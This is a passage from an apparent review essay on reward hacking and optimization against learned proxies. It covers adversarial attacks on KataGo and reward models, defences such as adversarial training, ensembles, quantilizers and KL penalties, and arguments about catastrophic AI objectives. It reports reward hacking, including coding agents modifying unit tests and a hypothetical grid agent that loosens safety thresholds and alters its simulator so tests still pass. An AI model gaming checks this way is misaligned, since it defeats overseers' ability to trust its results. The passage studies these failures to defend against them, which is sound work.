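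The acting adversary is the closest match, and the Go experiments resemble training against a reward model in the important respects. The attacker learned by reinforcement against a frozen network, did not have to stay close to a starting point, and was rewarded only for winning. It learned to capture rings because that won games, and it needed no intent to deceive KataGo. Self-driving cars that blocked on-ramps to raise their average speed exploited a hand-written objective in the same way.

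Wang and colleagues' attack on KataGo differs from training a chatbot against a reward model in two ways. First, the attack searched harder for flaws, because the attacker started from random weights and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, while a chatbot starts from fluent and mostly sensible answers. This suggests that a reward model is at less risk than KataGo was. The second difference suggests more risk, because a reward model gets no correction while a chatbot trains against it, unless engineers collect new human judgments. KataGo's training had corrected its estimates against actual wins and losses for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor, and the ring flaw survived because both players in those training games shared it.

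## Hardening the proxy or limiting the optimizer

Engineers who optimize against a learned proxy can reduce the damage by hardening the proxy, which means correcting the errors an optimizer would find, or by limiting the optimizer so that it is less likely to reach those errors. With reward models, hardening usually means changing the training data or combining several models, and limiting means keeping the chatbot's answers close to the ones it wrote before it was optimized against the reward model.

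### Training on answers that fool the reward model

The conservative surrogates described earlier lower the scores of whatever designs a search finds. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, search specifically for bad answers that score well. A high score alone doesn't show that an answer is bad, and having people check every answer would be expensive, so they compare the scores with those of another reward model.

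1. Train a chatbot by reinforcement learning to write answers that the target reward model scores high and the comparison model scores low.
2. Keep the answers that the target scores above the original chatbot's average for the same prompt, if the two models disagree about them far more than usual.
3. Pair each of these with one of the original chatbot's better answers, and label the original chatbot's answer as the preferred one.
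4. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.
5. Repeat the attack on the new model.

In step 1, the attacking chatbot's reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

$$V_{\text{target}}(x,y)-\lambda\,V_{\text{comparison}}(x,y)$$

as long as the target's score is above the threshold in step 2. Otherwise, the reward is always lower. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ from 8 to 12. With λ = 10, an answer that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the comparison model earns 21, while an answer that scores 3 on both earns −27. The search therefore avoids any bad answer that both models overrate, and Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss such answers.

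They attacked three leading reward models, and four human judges compared 50 pairs of answers for each method. An attack counted as successful if the judges preferred the answer that the reward model had scored lower. The last column shows the result of simply training a chatbot on the target model for three times as many steps as it took to get the best answers.

| Target | Example of an answer it scored too high | Success of the attack | Success of ordinary training for too long |
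|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | The prompt, repeated | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | A long text with gibberish in the middle | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | A text without punctuation | 79% | 18% |

Bukharin and colleagues then hardened smaller, 8-billion-parameter reward models. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Chatbots trained against the hardened models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against ordinary ones. In a test with a gold reward, the best score rose only a little, so hardening mainly delayed the decline. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test on held-out pairs, went from 83.3% to 84.0%, so an engineer comparing the two reward models there would have seen almost no difference.

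Adding more than about 1,000 of these pairs made the final chatbot worse, probably because the attacking chatbot's answers are too similar to one another. The procedure also took three times as much computation as ordinary training. The main doubt is whether the hardened models can resist other attacks. Bukharin and colleagues tested them only with the method they had hardened them against, and KataGo's defences also stopped the original attacker before new attackers beat them.

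*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports similar benefits from combining several kinds of adversarial training. Chatbots trained on the hardened reward models stayed closer to the original chatbot, and a language model acting as judge preferred their answers. Stronger adversarial training did not significantly increase the judge's preference further.

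### Borrowing answers from other prompts

Engineers don't need a search if they know what kind of cue the reward model should ignore. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) targets cues that don't depend on the prompt, such as length, bold type and stock opening phrases. In the paper's example, word count predicts the winner in 80% of the preference pairs.

Their remedy reuses existing answers. For each prompt, they take its own two answers and add four from two other prompts, which makes 15 possible pairs. If both answers belong to the prompt, the human label stands. If only one does, it wins, and if neither does, the pair is a tie. A long, well-formatted answer to the wrong question therefore loses to a short answer to the right one. If typical length doesn't vary between prompts, the longer answer wins only half of the eight pairs that mix an original answer with a borrowed one, and picking the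 longer answer is right on only 53% of the pairs that have a winner. The ties also penalize score differences that come from length alone.

Liu and colleagues prove that, under their causal model of preferences, training on these pairs removes the direct influence of such cues on the label. But the proof doesn't rule out a proxy that still rewards length. For example, a reward model could give 0 to every off-topic answer and 10 plus a bonus for length to every on-topic one. It would match all the added labels and still be right on 80% of the original pairs. A chatbot trained on it would learn to stay on topic and write as much as possible. The added pairs make word counting less useful overall, but they include no example of a longer on-topic answer being worse than a shorter one.

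Liu and colleagues' method nevertheless raised the accuracy of a reward model with 9 billion parameters from 80.61% to 84.15% on RewardBench. A chatbot trained on the new model's preferences won 52.49% of comparisons on AlpacaEval-2, a benchmark that corrects for answer length, compared with 33.46% for one trained on the old model's. Bukharin and colleagues found the method a strong competitor to their own, though training with it was less stable. One possible reason is that borrowed answers never fooled the ordinary reward model when Bukharin and colleagues used them as attacks. An adversarial search instead finds answers that are wrong in ways the reward model has missed. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) still describes reward models as easily hacked by length, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and other cues.

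### Ensembles and shared errors

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores, for example by averaging them. As with the bagged classifiers described earlier, this helps if the models make different mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how different the models need to be. They pretrained five language models, changing only the random seed, and trained five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out preference pairs. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

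Ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining worked best. In one test, best-of-n sampling chose among a chatbot's summaries of Reddit posts. A larger reward model judged the chosen summary better than an ordinary one 90% of the time when the choice was made by five models with different pretraining, 87.3% when the five shared their pretraining, and 85.3% when there was only one model.

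The ensembles failed when all their members made the same mistake. In the preference data for a general assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained a list. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers did. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble scored their quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it scored their accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that models trained on the same data tend to disagree on close calls but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction on answers unlike the training data.

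Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much protection an ensemble gives. Suppose that each of J models has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is then

$$v=\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

More models reduce the first term but can't bring v below ρσ². If the errors have light tails and an optimizer picks the best-scoring of K answers, the average amount by which the ensemble overrates the chosen answer is at most √(2v log K), apart from any constant error on the whole prompt. For the best of 1,000 answers and σ = 1:

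| Correlation between errors | Overrating with 1 model, at most | With 5 models | With 100 models | Average disagreement among 5 models, as a variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 0.08 |

With a correlation of 0.5, averaging 100 models helps about as much as averaging two independent ones. The last column shows that low disagreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the models agree most when averaging helps least. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every model overrates confident answers by one point, the scores are the same as if confident answers really were one point better. Only an outside measure of quality can distinguish the two cases.

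Some engineers average the scores of an ensemble of reward models and subtract a penalty for disagreement among them. In Bukharin and colleagues' experiments, disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with gold score on ordinary answers (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation on answers found by an attack (−0.70). A penalty therefore mostly adds noise until the optimizer has moved far from ordinary answers.

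Results from other settings fit this account. In a toy environment in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), single reward networks gave spuriously high rewards to situations missing from their training data. Averaging five networks eliminated the resulting failures. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models judged a chatbot's solutions to school math problems. The chatbot's accuracy rose at first, then fell while the combined reward kept rising, because it had found patterns of reasoning that most judges accepted even though the answers were wrong.

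### Choosing at random from the best answers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit the optimizer in a 2016 workshop paper. The abstract, in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, so it has no reason to avoid causing a crash. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as what people ordinarily do. It ranks these actions by the proxy's score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how common each is under the distribution.

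This makes any action in the top fraction 1/q times as likely as before and rules out all the others. So for any kind of harm, whether or not anyone has thought of it,

$$\Pr(\text{harm under the quantilizer})\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\,\Pr(\text{harm under the trusted distribution})$$

With q = 1%, a harm can become at most 100 times as likely. No other method with the same limit on every action can get a higher average score, because the quantilizer already gives the best-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows. Best-of-100 has the same limit, but if scores follow a bell curve, it averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.7 for the quantilizer.

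A stricter limit lowers the score. The table assumes the same bell curve and a harm with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring under the trusted distribution.

| Fraction q | Harm at most this many times as likely | Chance of the harm, at most | Average score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.001% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.01% | 2.7 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.4 |
| 0.0001% | 1 million | 100% | 4.9 |

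Going from the second row to the last adds 2.3 standard deviations to the score but makes the guarantee useless. A quantilizer with q = 1% moves the distribution by log 100, or 4.6 nats. Under the earlier formula from Aouad and colleagues, 5,000 comparisons can support about that much optimization.

The guarantee depends on harm being rare under the trusted distribution. In the earlier example with three answers, the chatbot gave the worst answer 2% of the time and the proxy scored it highest. A quantilizer with q = 50% gives that answer only 4% of the time, and its average quality is 0.88, higher than best-of-n achieved with any number of samples. With q = 10%, the quality is 0.80. With q = 2%, the quantilizer gives the worst answer every time. The essay *when to use quantilization* explains that the method assumes people rarely make the mistakes they might forget to include in their objective.

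The limit also weakens when a system makes many decisions in a row. If it quantilizes each of ten steps separately with q = 1%, a particular sequence of actions can become 10^20 times as likely. Keeping the limit at 100 for the whole sequence would require q = 63% at each step, which is hardly any selection. Quantilizing whole sequences avoids this problem. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* does this for systems with a finite number of situations and actions, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

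For a chatbot, engineers could sample 1,000 answers to each prompt and choose at random among the ten that score highest. This is roughly a quantilizer with q = 1%, but it multiplies the computation needed for each answer. Training a model to behave this way is harder, and a commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls it an open problem. A quantilizer is also limited by what it imitates, so if people would almost never carry out a brilliant plan, a quantilizer that imitates them with a modest q will almost never do so either.

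### Stopping early and penalizing change

The easiest way to limit an optimizer is to stop it before answers get worse. In Bukharin and colleagues' two settings, ordinary training produced its best chatbot after about 50 steps in one and 80 in the other. To find that point, engineers need a measure of quality that doesn't share the reward model's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues judged their chatbots with a large reward model trained on the same preference data and with a separate language model that had never seen that data. As the chatbots moved away from their starting point, quality fell more by the separate model's ratings, so engineers relying on the large reward model would have stopped too late.

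Early stopping also ends useful optimization along with the harmful kind. But stopping late isn't always disastrous. In Bukharin and colleagues' gold-reward test, many answers were still good after three times the best number of steps, with minor faults such as too much formatting.

A KL penalty instead subtracts β times the KL divergence from the average score during training. The distribution Q that maximizes the result is

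$$Q(y)\;\propto\;D(y)\,e^{V(y)/\beta}$$

where D is now the original chatbot's distribution. This gives a simple rule for when a flaw takes over. Suppose that ordinary answers all have the same score and the chatbot gives a flawed answer with a small probability p. The flawed answer becomes more common than all the ordinary ones together when its lead in score, divided by β, is greater than log(1/p). For a flaw with a probability of one in a million, log(1/p) is 13.8. If the flaw leads by 10 points and β is 1, the optimized chatbot gives the flawed answer about 2% of the time. If β is 0.5, it does so 99.8% of the time.

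A KL penalty therefore protects well against gibberish that the original chatbot would almost never write, but much less well against fluent mistakes that it makes occasionally. A quantilizer with q = 1% would give the flawed answer at most 0.01% of the time, however high its score. Eisenstein and colleagues note that a KL penalty doesn't correct the reward model, whose training answers often come from a different chatbot. They found that penalties and ensembles work better together than either does alone.

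### Whether fresh feedback is enough

Engineers can keep updating the reward model during training by asking people to judge the chatbot's latest answers. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR AI, accepts that this helps but warns that a chatbot may exploit the reward model faster than people can correct it.

One reader objected that a reward model only has to be right about the answers the chatbot currently writes. If the chatbot starts to exploit a flaw, the bad answers will be among those people judge, and the next update will correct the flaw. Each batch of judgments then allows a little more optimization. On this view, poor robustness only reduces sample efficiency, meaning that engineers need more judgments. The reader expected sample efficiency to improve as models grow.

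The change-of-measure bound gives this argument some support. Suppose each round of training makes no answer more than 10 times as likely, and new judgments after each round bring the reward model's average error on current answers back down to 0.01. The average error then never exceeds 0.1. After ten rounds, some answers could be 10 billion times as likely as at the start, although the engineers never relied on the reward model beyond a tenfold change between updates. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* similarly suggests that a learned reward can work for the system that trained alongside it and still fail when a new system trains on it from the beginning. Feedback can therefore keep a proxy accurate on the answers the optimizer reaches without making it accurate in general.

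One of the essay's writers partly agreed, but replied that the number of judgments needed could be too large to be practical. Suppose that 20 cues, in various combinations, lead a reward model to overrate answers. If one correction teaches it to ignore a cue everywhere, 20 corrections are enough. If each correction fixes only one combination, about a million are needed, and engineers might as well drop the reward model and have people reward the chatbot directly. The writer added that image classifiers remain vulnerable after deliberate adversarial training, so there is little reason to expect the accidental kind that happens during chatbot training to do better. The reader answered that companies already use the method successfully, and that the reward model needs to be accurate only on the chatbot's current answers.

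Whether to harden the proxy or limit the optimizer depends mostly on how widely a correction generalizes. Bukharin and colleagues' result favours hardening the proxy, since two rounds of about 1,000 pairs were enough to stop a highly successful attack. If each pair had corrected only a single answer, the attack would have kept finding others. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) also found that corrections can carry over. They trained one model to exploit a reward model and another to detect the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. A detector trained on one kind of task helped to suppress exploits in others. But a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more sycophantic, so exploits can carry over too.

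Other results are less favourable to hardening the proxy. Bukharin and colleagues' chatbots got worse when the reward model's training included too many adversarial pairs, and stronger adversarial training brought no clear gain in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. In Zhang and colleagues' gibberish experiment, a leading reward model in 2026 still failed completely under a search that received no corrections. But these experiments give little support to either approach, because they don't measure how many human judgments it takes to keep a reward model accurate as optimization continues. Bukharin and colleagues also labelled their adversarial pairs by comparing models, so their work can't reveal errors that people would catch but both models would miss.

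The essay suggests a procedure for measuring how many extra human judgments the reward model's lack of robustness requires. Engineers train the chatbot against the current reward model, ask people to judge its answers and update the reward model. They then return the chatbot to its earlier state and train it again, moving on only when people approve of its answers. The chatbot they keep would never have learned from a reward that people later rejected. Engineers would then compare the number of judgments used with the number needed for ordinary training.

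## Whether AI systems need objectives that withstand optimization

People can correct a chatbot's reward model between rounds of training because bad answers usually do little harm in the meantime. A more capable system that acts in the world might do serious damage before anyone corrected it. The argument that such a system needs an objective that withstands optimization has four premises:

1. People can't write down what they want as an exact rule, so the system's objective is learned from examples or judgments.
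2. The learned objective is accurate on average but badly wrong about some unusual options.
3. A capable system searches widely for the options that its objective scores highest.
4. Some of the options it finds score highly only because the objective is wrong about them, and they are bad enough to matter.

If all four premises hold, a more capable system is also more dangerous, because it is better at finding the errors. Image classifiers, Go programs and reward models provide good evidence for the second premise. They also support the fourth, but only where the harm is a wrong label, a lost game or a useless answer. The first premise matters less than it seems, because hand-written objectives can fail in the same way, as the average-speed rule did for the self-driving cars. Most of the dispute is about whether capable systems will search in the way the third premise describes, and whether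 the results would be catastrophic.

### Learning what a face looks like

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists weaknesses in the argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival. One is that neural networks might learn human values as well as they learn faces. People often call human values fragile, because leaving out one component could ruin the result. Grace points out that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose doesn't look normal. Yet networks trained on photographs of faces produce realistic ones, including the nose, although nobody gave them an exact specification of a face.

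Critics replied that generating a face is a different operation from maximizing a score. A face generator is trained to turn random numbers into images that resemble photographs drawn from a collection. It never searches for the most face-like image possible. Engineers could search for the image that a face-recognition network scores highest, but they don't, because the result, as with unconstrained activation maximization, looks nothing like a face. An AI system that looks for the highest-scoring plan is doing this kind of search.

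One of Grace's defenders suggested a different test. The random numbers fed to a generator usually follow a bell curve, so the single most probable list is all zeros, and the generator turns that list into a normal face. If the list has 512 numbers, a typical draw is about 23 units from all zeros, so the generator seems to cope well with an unusual input. But the most probable input needn't produce the most probable image, and neither is the same as the image that scores highest as a face.

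Maximizing probability can also go wrong when the probabilities are exactly right. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. Yet 100 tosses would all land heads only about once in 15 billion trillion attempts. Similarly, the text to which a language model assigns the highest probability can be a single word repeated over and over, although the text it ordinarily generates is fluent.

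Grace's comparison is therefore good evidence that networks can learn a complicated concept from examples, but weak evidence that the learned concept would stay accurate under a search for the inputs that score highest on it. A planner could perhaps work more like a face generator, sampling plans from a model of ordinary plans and nudging them towards higher value. Engineers already steer image generators this way. The safety of such a planner would depend on how strong the nudge is, just as the protection from a KL penalty depends on its weight.

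### Wanting a good grade or wanting a good result

Grace lists three reasons to expect AI systems to pursue goals: goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable, training may produce it unintentionally, and systems with some goal-directedness may become more goal-directed over time. But a system can pursue a goal without maximizing a score. Grace imagines AI systems that try to make a supermarket chain profitable much as an employee would, planning strategically but not trying to reorganize the universe around the chain's profits.

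Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, accept that nobody will build a grader (a function that evaluates plans) that withstands a thorough search by a very capable system. They conclude that engineers shouldn't build agents whose main aim is a high grade.

One example is a mother whose son has been getting into trouble at school. In one version, the boy comes to care about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well, and in the other, he comes to care about working hard and behaving well. At first he acts the same in both. Then the first boy notices that his mother has a crush on his gym teacher and unconsciously rates plans more highly if they involve the teacher, so he does less homework and spends more time near the gym. If he became superhumanly clever, he would look for an argument so persuasive that she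 would give any plan the top rating. The second boy has no reason to look for that argument, because finding it wouldn't involve any schoolwork.

The distinction doesn't rule out evaluating plans. Someone who thinks of five things to do with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun has evaluated plans while aiming for a good day out. The researchers also argue that a simpler goal wouldn't make a grader safe. A superintelligent search over everything an agent could do would exploit a grader for making diamonds or petting dogs as surely as one for human welfare. They take this as a sign that the fault lies in the design, which sets one part of a system to fool another.

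Critics reply that the conflict remains, but is now between the programmer and the agent. Suppose that a programmer trains an agent to value diamonds, and during training rewards it for the thought "this will make pretty, transparent rocks". The agent might then value clear quartz as well. The programmer would see a plan to fill warehouses with quartz as exploiting an error, but the agent would see it as an excellent way to get what it values. Even an agent that carefully avoids plans that would fool it doesn't protect against this, because by its own standards nothing has fooled it. Similarly, if the boy in the second version came to value difficult work instead of a good education, he might take harder and harder courses and fail them.

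The researchers who proposed the distinction answer that their design, an agent with its own values, needs only the right values, which the agent can then use its abilities to protect. An agent that aims for high grades must follow its grader and also be unable to fool it. They add that the values needn't be perfect, since a person with one strange impulse that took over only at the sight of a particular QR code would probably live much as before.

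This seems right but incomplete, because one large error can do more damage than two small ones. A grader also needs to withstand only the searches that a given agent can carry out. Another advantage of a grader is that people can change their evaluations after the agent is built, whereas with an agent that has its own values, they must decide during training what to reward.

A more technical disagreement is whether an agent with slightly wrong values would find the situations those values misjudge. An agent might have three networks, one that estimates how good a situation is, one that suggests actions and one that predicts their consequences. A search uses all three to pick the action that leads to the highest estimate. Critics say this search will find situations the first network overrates, whatever anyone calls the agent's values.

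Defenders of the design reply that training rewarded the agent only for making real diamonds, so the actions it considers are ways of making diamonds, and nothing has taught it to look for fakes. But when trainers correct a mistake, the correction may change only the network that estimates value. The network that suggests actions would then still suggest odd tricks, which could exploit new errors in the value estimates in a new environment.

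KataGo gives some support to both sides. Its search relies on estimates that contain the ring flaw, yet it beats the best human players, so search guided by an imperfect learned estimate doesn't always fail. But an opponent trained to beat it could lead it into positions where the estimates were wrong.

### Whether useful planning can do without a wide search

Critics also doubt that people will give up systems that search for high-scoring plans, because if such systems are more capable, they will tend to win in a competitive market. On this view, advising people not to build planners won't be enough, and researchers need a way to get the benefits of planning safely.

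Defenders of the design answer that searching all possible plans is wasteful as well as dangerous. People usually consider two or three plans drawn from habit and experience, and a sensible agent would avoid lines of thought likely to mislead it. This reduces the danger, but how much depends on where the two or three plans come from. If something has already selected them for a high score, considering only a few provides little safety.

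Suppose one ordinary plan in a million is a fake that the agent would rate above any genuine plan. An agent that considers three ordinary plans per decision picks a fake about three times in a million decisions. An agent that searches every plan picks a fake whenever one exists. The first agent is far safer, but over a million decisions it still has a 95% chance of picking at least one fake. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage a single fake can do.

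People aren't a reassuring example, because they consider few plans and still fall for scams and cults. In many of those cases, someone else designed the idea to be persuasive, which fits the view that the danger comes from deliberate search. But some destructive ideologies seem to come from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions. A system that did as much thinking as a whole society might come across such ideas as often as a society does.

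Organizations that give grants must also judge proposals written to impress them, and they try to make their evaluations harder to exploit rather than give up on grant-making. The defenders reply that funders have no choice, because people who want their money already exist, while engineers can choose whether to build a system that tries to exploit its own evaluator. That is a good reason to prefer a system that doesn't, if it works, but it doesn't show how to give an agent the right values.

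### Systems that mostly imitate

Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, teaches it to imitate human-written text by predicting the next token. The model then writes by sampling from its predictions. No part of this process scores finished answers and searches for better ones, so the argument's third premise does not hold. The model still makes mistakes, but they are not skewed toward those that some objective overrates. It needs robustness mainly against users who search for prompts that make it misbehave.

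Imitation limits what a system can achieve because an imitator, like a quantilizer, rarely does anything that people wouldn't do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy) distinguishes objectives that score actions directly, as imitation does, from consequentialist objectives, which score only outcomes. With a consequentialist objective, a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

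Reinforcement learning also searches for behavior that earns a high reward, but it does so during training. A chatbot trained on a reward model doesn't usually calculate a reward while it answers, and it needn't be aiming for one. In one well-known experiment, people compared clips of a simulated robot and rewarded it for attempts that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned to do backflips, and we needn't suppose that it learned to please the judges. The researchers who object to agents that aim for high grades accept this kind of training because they object only to what the finished agent aims for.

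But a training process can exploit an error even if the system being trained has no aims. Tiwari and colleagues' chatbot could end up giving the same empty sentence as its answer to every maths problem without planning to deceive the reward model or knowing that it existed. The distinction between wanting a grade and wanting a result does not help in such cases.

So the argument applies to a language model to the extent that selection by score has moved it away from imitation. A light round of reinforcement learning with a strong KL penalty does little to make rare flaws more common. Long training on tasks where only the final result counts gives the process more freedom, because nobody judges the steps. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy mention recent reports of coding agents that modified the unit tests (small programs that check whether code works) on which their scores depended. Engineers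 also reintroduce search after training if they use best-of-n sampling.

### When a fixed objective leads to disaster

Most known failures of this kind are harmless, so the argument needs a reason to think they would become catastrophic. The three researchers give conditions under which a consequentialist objective leads to catastrophe. In their model, every possible outcome has a true value between −1 and 1. The designer gives the agent a proxy for these values, fixed in advance. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and follows the policy, or way of acting, with the highest expected proxy score.

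They compare the result with two reference points. The first is the value of a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of what the designer wants. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the value when a perfectly capable agent maximizes an arbitrary objective, such as the output of a randomly initialized network. A superintelligent robot might rearrange the whole world to do so. The researchers assume that the second value is close to zero and the first is much higher, and they call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two. In their model, random behaviour is safe because it rarely changes much, but most outcomes that take skill to bring about are bad.

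A small example shows why a capable agent can do worse than a random policy. Suppose that one outcome in 100 is safe, that the agent will be able to reach one outcome in 1,000, and that a random policy ends safely 90% of the time. The designer can't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. The designer lists some safe outcomes and gives them the highest scores. If the agent can't reach any of them, it picks the reachable outcome with the highest proxy score, which is safe only 1% of the time.

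| Safe outcomes on the list | Chance that the agent can reach at least one | Chance of a safe result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 64% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 95% |

The list needs about 2,300 entries before the capable agent is as safe as the random policy, although every entry on it is correct.

The general theorem measures how much the proxy must reveal about the true values, in bits. Let v be the safety threshold, and let u be the average value from maximizing an arbitrary objective, plus half its standard deviation. For any one outcome, take the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face, and let p be the largest of these chances. An agent that performs at or above the threshold must have a proxy with at least

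$$\frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{u}+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-u}\right]$$

bits of information about the true values. The expression in brackets reflects how hard it is to identify a safe outcome, and 1/p is roughly how many the designer must identify in case the agent can't reach the others. With v = 0.5:

| Chance of reaching a given outcome, p | Bits needed if u = 0.01 | Bits needed if u = 0.000001 |
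|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 | 9,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 million | 9 million |
| 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion | 9 billion |
| 1 in a trillion | 2.3 trillion | 9 trillion |

The researchers expect the real requirement to be far larger. They consider a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid, where an outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs. Describing one such record might take terabytes, and the designer might need to identify millions or billions of them. The agent's proxy rewards few outages and good results in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The designer could forbid these changes after seeing them, but there are too many others to list in advance.

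They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. No matter how few bits the designer supplies, some proxy combined with some limit on optimization does better than the best uninformed policy, as long as some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. The limit works like the KL penalty in chatbot training. This resembles the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured with reward models, but the theorem doesn't specify where engineers should stop optimizing.

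### The assumptions that carry the result

The size of the requirement depends mostly on p, and therefore on how far the designer's judgments generalize. The main theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about a nearly identical one. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same value, and values are independent across groups. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the chance that the agent can reach a given group.

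If the groups are broad, p can be close to 1. For example, a capable agent could almost certainly bring about some future in which the power stays on. The requirement in the table then shrinks to between 2 and 9 bits. The researchers argue that generalization won't help this much, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together. That is plausible for narrow groups, such as records that differ in a few log entries, but much less plausible for broad ones. But outcomes in a broad group don't all have the same value, since the power might stay on because the agent has disabled the safety systems. The theorem doesn't determine how broad the groups are for real preferences. That question is close to the question of how widely corrections to a reward model generalize, and to Grace's question about how well networks learn human concepts.

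The model also assumes that the proxy contains no information about the environment beyond what the designer's preferences reveal. Without this assumption, the designer could list only outcomes that the agent can reach, and the factor 1/p would disappear. A reward model built on a language model violates the assumption to some degree, because its pretraining text describes the world as well as what people value. That text also supplies far more bits than human comparisons do. A comparison between two answers gives at most one bit, so the 100,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues used would, on their own, fall well short of the second row of the table.

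The agent must also be a true maximizer with a fixed objective. The researchers say that their results apply to any objective produced by modern industrial methods, but a system trained on such an objective won't necessarily behave like the agent in the model. They note that companies often stop reinforcement learning early and deploy systems with frozen weights, which don't explicitly optimize anything at that point. They leave open whether such systems might still behave as if they were optimizing, and whether continually updating the objective would prevent disaster.

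### How bad is catastrophic?

The same researchers have since changed their definition of catastrophe. An early version of their other paper based the definition on a maximally competent agent with an unrelated goal. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) now consider this a problem, because the definition's validity depends on what such an agent would do in a particular environment, which isn't obvious.

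The new definition keeps the idea of two reference points but removes the competent agent. The baseline value is what happens if nobody deploys the AI system. The orthogonal value is the value of a future that has nothing to do with what people want. Formally, that future follows the probability distribution with the shortest possible computer program, among those independent of people's preferences. With V∅ for the baseline value and V⊥ for the orthogonal value, a system's performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

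$$V\;\le\;\eta\,V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)\,V^{\emptyset}$$

A robot that knocks over a vase leaves the world slightly below the baseline, which counts as catastrophic only if η is tiny. A system that is catastrophic at η = 1 has undone everything that made the world better than an arbitrary one.

Marklund and colleagues calculate the baseline and orthogonal values for a small simulated world, a 48-by-48 grid with one good place and one bad place. People gradually move towards the good one. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from what people have already achieved and 3.7 from what they would achieve later. The orthogonal value is 0, so a system that brings the total down to 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic.

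Their more intuitive example is the computer game Minecraft, in which players build cities out of blocks. In a world of a billion cells with 440 kinds of block, a program of just 12 symbols describes the distribution that makes every arrangement equally likely. A random arrangement almost certainly contains no city, but also nothing the designer would detest, such as a city of giant spiders, so the orthogonal value is well above the worst possible one. This matches the usual worry about misaligned AI, that a system would destroy what people value as a side effect.

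The argument that every program this short gives a ruined city is informal, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that someone could invent a programming language in which the ideal city has the shortest description. The definition of catastrophe also uses the average value expected before the outcome is known. In the grid world, a system that doubles the baseline value 95% of the time and reduces it to zero the other 5% averages 14.8, well above the baseline, so the definition would not count it as catastrophic.
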